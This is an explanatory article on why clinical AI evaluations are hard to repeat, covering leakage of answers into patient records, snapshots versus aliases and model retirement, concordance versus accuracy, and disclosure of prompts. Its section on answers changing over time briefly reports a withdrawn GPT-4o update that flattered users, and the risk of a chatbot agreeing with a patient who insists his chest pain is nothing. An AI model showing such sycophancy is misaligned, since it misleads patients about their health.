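# Reproducibility of clinical AI evaluations: prompts, model versions, patient records and the case of retrospective telehealth studies

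## What it takes to repeat a clinical AI evaluation

A clinical AI evaluation is a study that measures how well an AI system does a piece of medical work, such as naming the likely diagnosis from a patient's description of her symptoms. Hospitals, regulators and companies rely on these studies when they decide whether to allow a system to be used with patients, so it matters whether people outside the original team can check the results. Often they can't, because the system usually belongs to a company that keeps changing it, and confidentiality rules prevent other researchers from seeing the patient records. Both problems arise in the company Doctronic's 2025 study of 500 telehealth visits, in which patients receive care by video, telephone or text message.

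### One case, from record to result

A 34-year-old woman starts a telehealth visit by typing that urinating has burned for three days and that she has no fever or back pain. A clinician joins by video, asks a few questions, diagnoses acute cystitis (a bladder infection) and prescribes an antibiotic. The case record contains her messages, the clinician's notes, the diagnosis and the prescription. A year later, a research team wants to know whether an AI system would have made the same diagnosis in her case and in 199 others.

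The team first has to decide how much of the patient record to give the system. If the text includes the prescription, it reveals the answer. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, call this temporal leakage and recommend supplying only what was available at the point in the patient's care being evaluated. So the team cuts the record off just before the clinician's diagnosis.

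The trimmed record then goes to the system under test, which is everything that turns a case into an answer. Its main component is a large language model, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer has adjusted on huge quantities of text until the model can predict how a text is likely to continue. The model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To produce an answer, the software calculates a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Other software usually surrounds the model, such as a retrieval step that looks up passages in medical guidelines or a tool that checks drug interactions. A change in any of these components can change the answer.

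Many teams use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their program send a request to the provider's computers and receive text back, rather than running the model on their own machines. According to the API documentation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a simple request contains the name of a model and an input, and the developer can add instructions that take priority over the input. These standing instructions form the system prompt. In the example, the system prompt might tell the model to list the most likely diagnosis first and two alternatives after it, and the input would be the woman's trimmed record. The system prompt and the input together make up the prompt. The model name may be a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of the model, or an alias that the provider can point to a different version at any time.

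Using an API also keeps the cases separate. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* that an ordinary chatbot session carries earlier exchanges forward, so one answer can influence the next, whereas each API call is independent unless the researcher deliberately includes previous text.

The request can also include sampling settings, which control how the model selects each token. A low temperature makes it select the most likely tokens more often. Top-p excludes unlikely tokens, and a seed, if the provider supports it, fixes the random numbers used in the selection.

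The model lists acute cystitis first, then urethritis (an inflammation of the urethra) from a sexually transmitted infection, then vaginitis. If the team sends the same request again, the third item may differ. In a less clear case the first may differ too, because random sampling will sometimes select a diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of 25 percent over one at 70 percent. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't reliably eliminate it, since the provider's systems add some variation and some services reject or ignore the setting. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, repeatedly sent identical requests to fourteen commercial deployments, and every deployment returned differing assessments for at least one request.

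To judge whether an output is right, the team needs a reference standard to compare it with. Here the standard is the clinician's diagnosis, but it could also be an expert panel's verdict or what happened to the patient afterwards. These differ a good deal in how reliable they are.

A grader then makes the comparison, using a rule the team has written. The rule covers questions such as whether "lower urinary tract infection" matches "acute cystitis" and whether a correct diagnosis in second place counts. The grader may be a clinician or an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the outputs of the first.

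The last step is the statistical analysis, which turns 200 grades into a published figure. If 160 cases match, the result is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 74 to 85 percent that reflects the uncertainty from having only 200 cases. Researchers also have to choose whether the analysis code counts a case as a failure or leaves it out if a request timed out or the output contains no diagnosis.

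### Recomputation, re-run and replication

Repeating this evaluation could mean several different things, and sources disagree on what to call them. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from new data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use "reproducibility" for a test on new data and "replicability" for one with the same data, code and model. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its own definitions of the two terms and announced the change in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A claim that a study "is reproducible" therefore means little unless the author says what stays the same and what is new.

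Repeating a clinical AI evaluation can mean three things. Recomputation calculates the published figures again from the saved outputs and grades, without calling any model. A re-run puts the same cases through the same system again and grades the new outputs in the same way. Replication tests the same claim on new cases, usually with a different team.

| Part of the evaluation | Recomputation | Re-run | Replication |
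|---|---|---|---|
| Case records | None | The original cases | New cases |
| System under test, with prompts and settings | None | The original system | The original system, or a comparable one if the claim is a general one |
| Outputs | The saved outputs | New outputs, with the saved ones for comparison | New outputs |
| Reference standard | Only as it enters the saved grades | The original reference answers | New reference answers of the same type |
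| Grader | The saved grades | The original grader and rule | The same rule, often with new graders |
| Statistical analysis | The original code and data tables | The original code | The original method |
| What it can reveal | Arithmetic errors and undisclosed analysis choices | An unstable or changed system | A finding that does not generalise |

Recomputation takes the least effort of these, and it is still possible after the model is no longer available. *CausalVerify* (2026), a study of how language models perform statistical analyses, includes a command that recalculates every printed number from the released files. The paper also states that nobody can regenerate the model outputs, because the requests used model aliases rather than fixed versions. Checks of this kind can expose undocumented choices. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own ranking of eight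 model variants and found that several results depended on such choices, including how long a slow model could take before it counted as unavailable. These choices can change a headline result even when every model output stays the same.

A re-run requires the cases, a working copy of the system and a sensible criterion of success. Identical wording is too strict a test because outputs vary even when nothing has changed. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose treating a single run as one draw from a distribution of possible results and checking whether the repetition recovers the same distribution. If the original team ran its 200 cases ten times and scored between 78 and 82 percent, a re-run that scores 79 percent is consistent with those results, while a score of 70 percent suggests that the system, or perhaps the grader, has changed. If the original team ran the cases only once, a score of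 70 percent is much harder to interpret because nobody knows how much the score varies between runs.

Neither recomputation nor a re-run can establish that the answers were right, because a system that gives the same wrong diagnosis every time will pass every re-run. The National Academies illustrate this with an archery target whose arrows are clustered in the outer ring.

Replication tests whether the finding holds beyond the original patients. The 200 visits may all come from one company whose patients are young and mostly have simple complaints. Agreement of 80 percent in that group may fall to 65 percent among older patients with several illnesses. The first team's result can still be correct after such a drop, but it applies to a narrower group of patients than it seemed to.

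### Retrospective and prospective studies

The invented study is retrospective because it analyses records of care that had already taken place. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, defines a study as prospective if the researchers planned the data collection before anyone performed the test and the reference standard, and as retrospective if they planned it afterwards. By that definition, a study can be retrospective even when the AI system ran during the visit, as long as the researchers decided only later to compare the stored outputs with the stored diagnoses.

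Retrospective studies are quick, put no patient at risk and suit re-runs well because the cases already exist as text, but relying on existing text also causes their weaknesses. The record contains the answers to questions the clinician thought to ask, so an AI system working from it benefits from the clinician's judgment. If the system conducts its own interview, a later version may ask the patient something the earlier one did not, and the saved transcript will hold no reply. Selection matters too, which is why the checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues includes an item on whether the participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. A team that picks well-documented visits will tend to leave out the confusing ones.

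Above all, the woman received the clinician's treatment, so if the AI system had recommended a different one, no record could show how she would have fared on it. McKinney and colleagues describe stages of evidence that begin with retrospective testing. The next stage is silent prospective deployment, in which the system runs on live cases but its answers are not used in care. The last is a randomised comparison with routine care. Only this last stage lets researchers use a fair comparison group to measure how the AI's advice affects patients.

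### Why concordance is not accuracy

The 80 percent in the example is a concordance figure, the share of cases in which the AI system and the clinician agree under a stated rule. It does not measure how often the AI system was right. Suppose the woman's symptoms persist, a urine culture finds no bacteria of the kind that cause cystitis, and a later test finds chlamydia. The grader would have recorded a match even though the clinician and the AI system were both wrong.

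The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addressed this problem in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The agency uses "reference standard" to mean the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition, a stricter sense than in much of the AI literature. One clinician's impression at the end of a short video visit will often fall short of that standard. When a study uses a weaker comparison, the guidance allows claims about agreement but not accuracy. An AI system's concordance with clinicians would fall whether it diagnosed better or worse than they did, and the FDA sees no statistical way to tell which happened.

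A single overall percentage can also hide disagreement on the cases that matter most. Suppose the clinicians sent 10 of the 200 patients to an emergency department, and the AI system recommended this for 2 of those 10 and for nobody else. The AI system and the clinicians would agree on 192 of the 200 patients, or 96 percent, even though the system missed 8 of the 10 emergency referrals. It is more informative to report the share of the clinicians' referrals that the AI system also recommended, which is 2 of 10, or 20 percent. The FDA calls this positive percent agreement. A report should state whose referrals are the denominator, because the clinicians also referred both of the patients the AI system did, so dividing by the system's referrals gives 100 percent.

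Many teams respond by sending the disagreements to an expert panel and counting the cases that the panel decides in the AI's favour. The FDA advises against using the revised totals. The procedure assumes that every agreed case is correct, and the woman with chlamydia is among the agreed cases. Estimating accuracy would require a panel good enough to serve as a true reference standard, and the panel would also have to examine at least a sample of the agreements.

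The clinician's diagnosis must also be independent of the AI's suggestion. If the clinician had read the suggestion before making the diagnosis, some of the agreement between them would be due to the suggestion. Bossuyt and colleagues therefore ask authors to report whether the people who set the reference standard could see the test result.

### Proprietary systems and private records

Most of this applies to any diagnostic test, but two obstacles make clinical AI harder to check than, say, a blood test that any laboratory can buy.

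One obstacle to repeating an evaluation is that the systems are proprietary. A telehealth product may be built by one company and use a language model supplied by another. The first may treat its prompts as a trade secret, and the second may change or withdraw the model. An outsider who wants to re-run the study depends on both companies.

The records are also private. A hospital or company may refuse to release them even after de-identifying them, which means removing identifying details to a legal standard. It may also withhold the model's outputs, since these tend to repeat details from the records ("a 34-year-old woman with three days of burning"). Readers can then check only part of the evaluation. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), which ran consumer complaints through a language-model pipeline, is an example from outside medicine. It withholds the raw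 prompts, responses and records, so readers can verify the calculations but cannot replay what the model did.

The obstacles also make each other worse. Using a commercial API sends the data to external servers, as Park and colleagues note, so a reviewer with lawful access to the records may still lack permission to submit them to the system under test. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download, keep and run, allows the records to stay inside the hospital. But testing that model cannot replace re-running the commercial product that patients used.

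## Recording exactly which AI system was tested

Anyone who wants to re-run a study needs to find the same system. Suppose the team with the 200 telehealth visits writes in its methods section only that it "used GPT-4". GPT-4 had several versions and was available through a chat app or an API, so a second team wouldn't know which version to request, how to access it, or what the first team had built around it.

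### What a complete entry contains

The entry begins with the provider and the snapshot identifier. A model name such as GPT-4o may be too vague, because OpenAI lists two snapshots of it, one from August 2024 and one from November 2024.

The next detail to record is the access route, which may be the API, a consumer app such as ChatGPT, or a cloud company that resells the model. An app can add its own instructions, memory of earlier chats and limits. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability*, Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues (2026) asked four chat tools to simplify 60 German medical texts. Microsoft Copilot accepted only 4,000 characters at a time, so they had to split the texts across several requests. Copilot produced the most readable results of the four, and the splitting may have contributed.

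The dates of use matter because the same name can refer to different models at different times. A single date range isn't enough for a retrospective study in which the AI ran during the visits. Visits collected over six months may have involved several versions of the product, so the company's logs need to record the version used in each visit.

The settings include sampling, the tools the model could use and the amount of reasoning, the text the model generates for itself before it answers. Defaults belong in the entry too. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has four reasoning levels and uses "high" unless the developer chooses another. The API version can also matter. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company removed temperature and top-p from the API version of 21 October 2026, so a request that includes either returns an error under that version.

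If the system looks up medical guidelines, the team should record the retrieval index, which is the store of documents it searches. A new guideline on bladder infections could change the antibiotic the system recommends even if the model stays the same. Safety filters are separate programs that block or replace some answers. The team should record when they do, because a blocked answer otherwise looks like a failure of the model.

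Some products also use routing, in which software decides which of several models handles each question. Others are multi-agent systems, in which one model might interview the patient, another propose a diagnosis and a third check it. The entry for such products needs to include the model that handled each case and the snapshot used for each role. On 12 November 2026 Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model for its Antigravity agent, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. A record that gave only the agent's name would not show that change. If a language model grades the results, its version needs to be recorded too.

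An entry for the invented study could look like this:

| Item | Bad entry | Complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | GPT-4 | OpenAI, gpt-5-2025-08-07 |
| Access route | Not stated | OpenAI's own API (Responses API) |
| Dates of use | Not stated | 2 to 4 March 2026, with a time stored for each output |
| Settings | Not stated | Reasoning effort medium; no temperature sent |
| Tools | Not stated | Drug-interaction checker 3.1; web search off |
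| Retrieval index | Not stated | 412 guideline documents, index built 20 February 2026, five passages per case |
| Safety filters | Not stated | Provider's defaults, plus the company's self-harm filter 1.4, which blocked 3 of 200 answers |
| Routing | Not stated | None |
| Component models | Not stated | Summary of the visit: gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. Diagnosis: gpt-5-2025-08-07 |

Even the complete entry is useful for only a short time, because OpenAI will shut down both of these snapshots on 11 December 2026, nine months after the hypothetical test.

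### Aliases, snapshots and redirected requests

An alias is convenient for a company that always wants the newest model, but it can change which model is being tested partway through a study. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to one model on 21 January 2026 and to another on 19 May. A team that used it from February to June would have tested two models, perhaps without noticing, and reported their average score as that of a single model.

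A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists gpt-5.2-chat-latest under the heading "model snapshots". Google Cloud's *model versions* lists gemini-2.5-pro both as an alias that updates automatically and as the stable version it points to. Anthropic used to put a date in its identifiers, as in claude-opus-4-5-20251101, but its newer ones, starting with claude-opus-4-6, have none. A team should check how the provider defines a name before relying on it, and record the dates of use in any case.

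A precise identifier doesn't guarantee that later requests will reach the same model. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026. Since 8 October, its developer API has redirected requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash, a change Google first mentioned in its release notes that same day. A team re-running an August study this winter could get 200 plausible answers from a different model. On 1 December, Google also began redirecting requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash, which belongs to another product line. By contrast, requests to retired Anthropic models fail. This is inconvenient for a company with a working product, but an error is better for researchers than a substitute they don't know about.

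APIs commonly return a model name with each answer. A team that saves this name for every case, along with the name in the request, may catch a redirect to a different model. The team still depends on the provider to report the name accurately.

Even within one company, the same identifier can lead to different models depending on the access route. On 16 November, five weeks after the redirect, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed gemini-3.7-flash among the models available through the company's service for businesses. Consumer apps and APIs can also retire a model at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu on 13 February 2026 but did not change the API then, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported. The API will keep the two GPT-4o snapshots until 14 January 2027.

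### How long a snapshot stays available

As of early December 2026, the main providers handle retirement as follows:

| Provider | Notice | What happens to later requests | Access after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | The standard API refuses them | Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
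| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with an error | None for now, but the company preserves the weights |
| Google, API for developers | Varies; 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google redirects some to a newer model | None for redirected models |
| Google Cloud | Google sets the date after it releases the next stable version | They usually fail with an error | None |

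OpenAI's notice periods are minimums, with an exception for safety and legal compliance, but the dates on its list don't always match them. GPT-5 received six months' notice, but on 14 October 2026 the company announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later. The list includes no reason for the difference.

These periods are short compared with the time medical research takes. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 fourteen months after the date in its identifier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 snapshot will have lasted sixteen months. A team that spends three months on testing and a year on writing and peer review may publish its results just as the model becomes unavailable.

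Outside researchers can lose access to a model before the original team does. On 18 September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. The original team could still have re-run its study, but an independent reviewer with a new account could not. Google Cloud similarly blocks new access to models one month before retiring them. Models may also stop working before their published shutdown dates. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, several users reported that the model had begun returning errors before its listed date of 16 October. These are customers' accounts and may reflect a temporary fault, but that would also prevent a re-run.

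Of the three, only Anthropic commits in its retirement policy to preserving weights, the parameters that make up the model. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies" and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until it does, researchers can't use the preserved weights to re-run an evaluation. The weights would also restore only the model, so the company behind a telehealth product would have to preserve its retrieval index, filters and prompts separately.

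A model can remain available through a cloud company after its developer retires it, since Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages. A team that switches to one of these services should record the switch and rerun some of the saved cases to check that the answers still look similar.

### Evidence that answers change

The best-known demonstration is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Identifying primes has little to do with medicine, and the drop doesn't mean the model had become worse in general. But a paper that named only "GPT-4" could have reported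 either figure, depending on which version it tested.

A live product can also change and then change back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained of excessive flattery. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. It could affect how a health chatbot responds to a patient who insists that his chest pain is nothing. A study of such responses could have had one result during the update and another a few weeks later, and its methods section would have named the model as "GPT-4o" both times.

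When a provider replaces a model, the new one isn't necessarily better at a particular medical task. Miftaroski and colleagues scored their simplified texts with a German readability formula that corresponds roughly to years of schooling. The original texts averaged 11.2. ChatGPT-3.5 lowered the average to 10.0, but the newer ChatGPT-4o lowered it only to 10.6. They compared two models over the same few months in 2024, so the result doesn't measure how one model changed over time, and they didn't test whether the gap could be chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that this year's model will do at least as well as last year's. A re-run can't settle the matter, because the exact versions are no longer publicly available.

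Teams can look for such changes by sending the system the same set of cases at intervals. They should compare the answers case by case, because a system could get 160 of 200 right in both March and September even if 12 answers had changed from right to wrong and 12 others from wrong to right. Teams also need several runs on each date, as with any re-run.

### Testing consumer chatbots from outside

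This is harder with the chatbots that patients use at home. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) ran into five problems when they tried to find out whether these products give different health answers to different people. They invented users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about attitudes to vaccination and reproduction into multi-turn conversations.

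Their first difficulty was that simple factual questions produced stable answers, which hid the sycophancy that emerged over longer conversations. A test of single questions could therefore miss the behaviour that matters most when a frightened patient disputes an answer.

The researchers also couldn't tell which information about a user affected the answers. The companies don't disclose whether their products use location, cookies, earlier chats or subscription type, and the researchers couldn't always reset a session to a clean state. If two invented patients received different advice, the cause might have been personalisation or chance.

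It was also hard to run enough conversations, because the companies' terms of service restrict automated testing and their systems detect and block it. An API avoids these restrictions, but it may lack the app's memory, routing and filters, so a good result through the API doesn't show that the app is safe.

Grading was difficult because an answer can be factually correct and still reassure a patient too much. Human reviewers can notice this, but their judgements are hard to standardise, and an LLM judge may share the tested model's bias towards agreeable answers.

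The companies also changed the products without giving them traceable version identifiers. Investigators in a drug trial state the formulation and dose, but researchers studying a consumer chatbot often have no equivalent to report. Without that information, if a second team sees different behaviour, nobody can tell whether the first team made a mistake or the product changed.

Gorijavolu and colleagues conclude that no reliable framework yet exists for independent testing of these products in ordinary use. Their paper describes what stopped them but doesn't measure how often answers differed between the invented users, so it doesn't show whether patients actually receive unequal advice. They make a good case that outsiders can't currently find out. They want companies to disclose which kinds of user information affect health answers, publish stable version identifiers with useful lists of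 changes, and let independent researchers test at scale without risking a ban or a lawsuit. They also want regulators to require monitoring after release, as regulators can for medical devices.

Of these proposals, version identifiers look like the easiest to adopt, since a company has to know what it is running. A telehealth company could print one at the bottom of every transcript without revealing its prompts or its supplier. Until companies do this, testers can at least record the time of each conversation, the type of account, the country, the device, whether memory was on and any model name on the screen. They should also save the whole conversation. These records let others judge how similar a later test was, even if the original product is no longer available.

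### Choosing between a snapshot, an open-weight model and the live product

For most teams, the cheapest way to get a stable system is to pin a snapshot, which means requesting it by its exact identifier every time. The fees can be small: Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) report in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* that they spent $109.45 on API access for an entire competition in answering patients' questions from their medical records, including trials of many models and prompts. But providers eventually retire snapshots, and a system that combines several models can be re-run only until the first of them becomes unavailable. For one of the tasks, the team combined the answers of three commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic retired that model on 30 November 2026, so nobody can re-run the combination through the company's own API.

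Downloading an open-weight model removes this problem, since no provider can change or withdraw the team's copy. The team then needs to record the exact version of the files, the software that runs them and any compression of the parameters, which is often used to fit a large model onto a smaller machine and can alter the answers. Using an open-weight model only through a hosting service doesn't give the same protection. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the removal of two open-weight OpenAI models from the data company's service on 1 May 2026. Customers who had used them only there had to find another host or their own hardware.

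Using an open-weight model means paying for that hardware. Jonker and colleagues ran models of up to about 70 billion parameters on at most two NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, which many hospitals could afford, but they used paid APIs for anything larger. Weaker performance may be a bigger drawback. One task was to find the sentences in a patient's record that helped to answer a question, and it was scored from 0 to 100 with penalties for missed and irrelevant sentences. The commercial models typically scored above 50 and did about equally well with different prompts. The open-weight models scored much lower and depended more on the wording, and some combinations of model and prompt scored zero because the software couldn't read their output. However, MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model adapted for medicine, was highly competitive with the right prompt. These comparisons used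 only 20 practice cases, and both kinds of model have changed since, so a hospital would need to repeat the comparison on its own task.

The remaining option is to test the live product and date the result. This measures what patients receive, including the filters and hidden instructions that a test through the API leaves out. It takes more work, since a person may have to type each conversation, and real patient records generally can't go into a public app, so the team needs invented cases. Nobody outside the company can re-run the test once the product changes. The result is therefore best reported in the past tense, as in "on 3 March 2026 the app recommended emergency care in 41 of 50 cases", because the present tense suggests that the app still behaves this way.

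Some researchers reasonably prefer to test the live product, because patients never use a snapshot. Miftaroski and colleagues chose chat apps because ordinary people don't use APIs or adjust model settings. A repeatable result is of little use to a regulator if no patient uses the system tested. Testing a snapshot may also overstate the product's performance if the company's filters or routing make its answers worse.

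A team can send the same 50 invented cases to the live product and to a pinned snapshot on the same day, grade the answers by the same rule and repeat both tests every three months. The snapshot then works as a control. If the live product's score falls from 82 to 70 percent while the snapshot's stays near 80, the product has probably changed. If both fall together, the team should look first at its grader. Before the vendor retires the snapshot, the team can test it alongside its successor for one round and measure the difference, so that the series can continue. In a study that has to last several years, an open-weight model can serve as the control even if its answers are worse, because a control mainly has to be stable.

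## Disclosing the prompts

Even with the right model snapshot, a second team still needs the exact prompts that the first team used. Suppose the methods section of the telehealth study reads "we asked the model for the most likely diagnosis and two alternatives". Hundreds of different prompts fit that description, and they probably wouldn't all produce a score of 80 percent. Such gaps are common. None of the eight studies in the scoping review *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* gave its prompts in full.

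### What full disclosure contains

Disclosure starts with the exact words of the system prompt and the user template. The template is the fixed text around each case, with placeholders where the software inserts details such as the patient's age and messages.

Many prompts also contain worked examples (sample cases with their answers), which are easy to leave out because they are long. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* prints its prompts in a text box, but the detailed example for two of them is only in the online code repository. Examples can change the results a great deal. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave 4,183 medical exam questions to a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. Adding three worked examples lowered its accuracy from 47.6 to 35.7 percent. With the examples, the model answered "A" to 76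 percent of the questions, although A was correct for only 32 percent.

Readers also need to know which parts of the patient's record went into the prompt, in what order, and what the software cut when a record was too long. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested such cuts on 1,000 research questions that a model had to answer from a paper's abstract. The model got 44.5 percent right when given one half of the abstract and 13.8 percent when given the other half, which is worse than the 34.5 percent it scored with no abstract.

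According to the paper's table, the model did badly when given the first half of the abstract, but the discussion attributes the bad result to removing that half. The table is more likely to be right, because abstracts usually end with their conclusions and the model scored 41.9 percent when it was given only those. If so, the paper's advice to shorten texts from the end is backwards. Sadanandan and Behzadan published their code, so readers can check which half was removed.

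The disclosure should also include the required output format and the code that reads the answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan told the model to reason step by step, accuracy fell to 41.9 percent, and they concluded that the reasoning caused the drop. But they limited each output to 256 tokens, and their code took the first valid letter it found as the answer. In one example they printed, the output starts by discussing option A, breaks off before reaching a conclusion and is counted as an "A". The model may never have chosen A, so the length limit and the code could account for part of the drop.

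If the model can use tools, the prompt also includes a written description of each one. A model will probably check drug interactions more often if the tool's description includes an instruction to do so before naming any drug. For a system that works in several steps, the team should list the order of the turns and the earlier text that each request contained.

Finally, the team should publish the code that joins these pieces and sends them to the model. In *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026) ran the same model and prompt through two functions of one software library. Both functions should have given the same output every time, but the answers sometimes diverged after a few words and ended with different diagnoses.

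A paraphrase omits nearly all of this. A screenshot of a chat window is little better, since it shows one exchange without the system prompt or the placeholders, and another team would have to retype it. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* prints English translations of prompts that the researchers sent in Dutch, which help most readers but aren't enough to re-run the study.

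Even careful authors make copying errors. The "exact" template in Sadanandan and Behzadan's appendix ends with "Answer with just the letter", but a prompt they describe as verbatim ends with "Answer with a single letter". A team can avoid this by having its software save the full text of each request it sends, and by publishing one such request for an invented patient.

### How much the wording matters

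D'Amario and colleagues tested six small open-weight medical models on 91 exam questions about children's hormone disorders. They set the temperature to zero and asked every question with two prompts. In prompt A, they asked for one paragraph giving the most likely answer and the reasoning. In prompt B, they asked for a choice and then the reasoning steps. A methods section could describe either prompt as "we asked the model to choose an answer and explain it".

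The best model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, scored 35 percent with both prompts but gave the same answer to only 64 percent of the questions. Diabetica-o1 and Diabetica-7B gave matching answers to 52 and 70 percent, respectively, and their accuracy also barely changed. Meditron3-8B was nearly as accurate as the best model when given prompt A but produced no output when given prompt B. A second team that guessed the prompt's wording might therefore reproduce the published score while getting different answers for a third or more of the patients.

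D'Amario and colleagues call the difference between the prompts semantically negligible. That is debatable, since only prompt A limits the length and only prompt B explicitly puts the choice before the reasoning. The appendix prints both prompts, so readers can judge for themselves. The models' low scores also matter, because a model that is often close to guessing will change its answers easily. Guessing would get about 20 percent right.

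The researchers also ran prompt A on a second computer with a different build of CUDA, the software that runs programs on NVIDIA's graphics processors. The four best models each gave the same answer on both computers to between 45 and 75 percent of the questions. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B did so for 60 percent, so changing the computer altered slightly more of its answers than changing the prompt did. The second computer also had a different graphics processor, so the CUDA build may not have caused the differences. Whatever the cause, using exactly the same prompt doesn't guarantee the same answers on another computer.

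Hariprasad (2026) tested larger changes in wording in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*. She took 200 questions from each of three medical question sets and wrote each in five styles: the original, a formal version, a simplified one, a bare question, and a role-play version that told the model to answer as a practising physician. Five small models answered all of them at temperature zero. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Phi-3 Mini scored 48 percent with the bare question and 26.5 percent with role-play. It gave the same answer in all five styles for only a fifth of the questions. Gemma 2 did so for nearly two thirds but got only 40 percent right.

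Hariprasad concludes that healthcare systems should avoid role-play prompts, but her results are more mixed. On questions about research abstracts, Llama 3.2 did at least as well with role-play as with any other style, and Phi-3 Mini did worst with the bare question, which had worked best for it on the licensing exam. She also allowed only ten tokens per answer, so a model that began with a remark in character could have run out of space before giving a letter. In contrast to her conclusion, the review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* reports that a short line casting the model as an expert raised the average accuracy of seven leading models from 83.6 to 90.0 percent on questions about preventing heart infections in dental patients. Because the effect of such a line varies, a reader can't predict how an undisclosed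 one changed the results and correct for it.

Leading commercial models seem to be steadier across prompts, as Jonker and colleagues found in their competition. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models whether chest X-rays were abnormal, using four prompts with the same content. It measured agreement between the prompts with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement expected by chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.75 in one experiment and 0.95 in another, while the weakest open-weight model scored 0.05 and 0.24. This is reassuring for teams that use leading commercial models, though a yes-or-no question leaves less room for variation than an open list of diagnoses.

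The wording of a patient's message can also affect the model's answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with physicians on decisions such as whether a patient needed an in-person visit. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original texts (91.7 against 90.5 percent), but its accuracy fell by 10 points on a version with more colourful, emotional language. The rewrites changed either the tone or the patient's gender, and some may have altered the medical content. But even on cases where most physicians kept to their original decision, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average. A team that tidies or summarises patients' messages before the model receives them should therefore publish that step as part of the prompt.

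### Prompts tuned on the test cases

The final prompt doesn't show how the team arrived at it. Suppose the telehealth team tried 20 prompts on its 200 visits and published the best result, even though all 20 would score 80 percent in the long run. With 200 visits, chance alone moves a score by about 3 points either way, and if the 20 scores varied independently, the highest would average about 85 percent. In practice the scores would tend to rise and fall together because the prompts are tested on the same visits, so the published figure would be inflated by less, but it would still be too high.

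*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A team can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it's natural to keep changing a prompt while the results look wrong and stop once they look right. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) also points out that the number of possible versions of a study grows quickly, because each choice multiplies the others. Twelve wordings, three models and four temperatures make 144 versions, even before counting the different ways to handle failed requests.

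*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) rejects the comparison with p-hacking. It argues that a model has no performance of its own for a prompt to distort, because the model can answer a question only when combined with a prompt and a method of selecting tokens. This is largely right for a medical product, so the company should look for the best prompt it can find and the study should test that prompt. An optimised prompt, for example, raised the share of recorded symptoms that the model detected in 236 Dutch emergency reports from 81 to 86 percent. But this does not justify choosing the prompt on the same cases used to calculate the published score.

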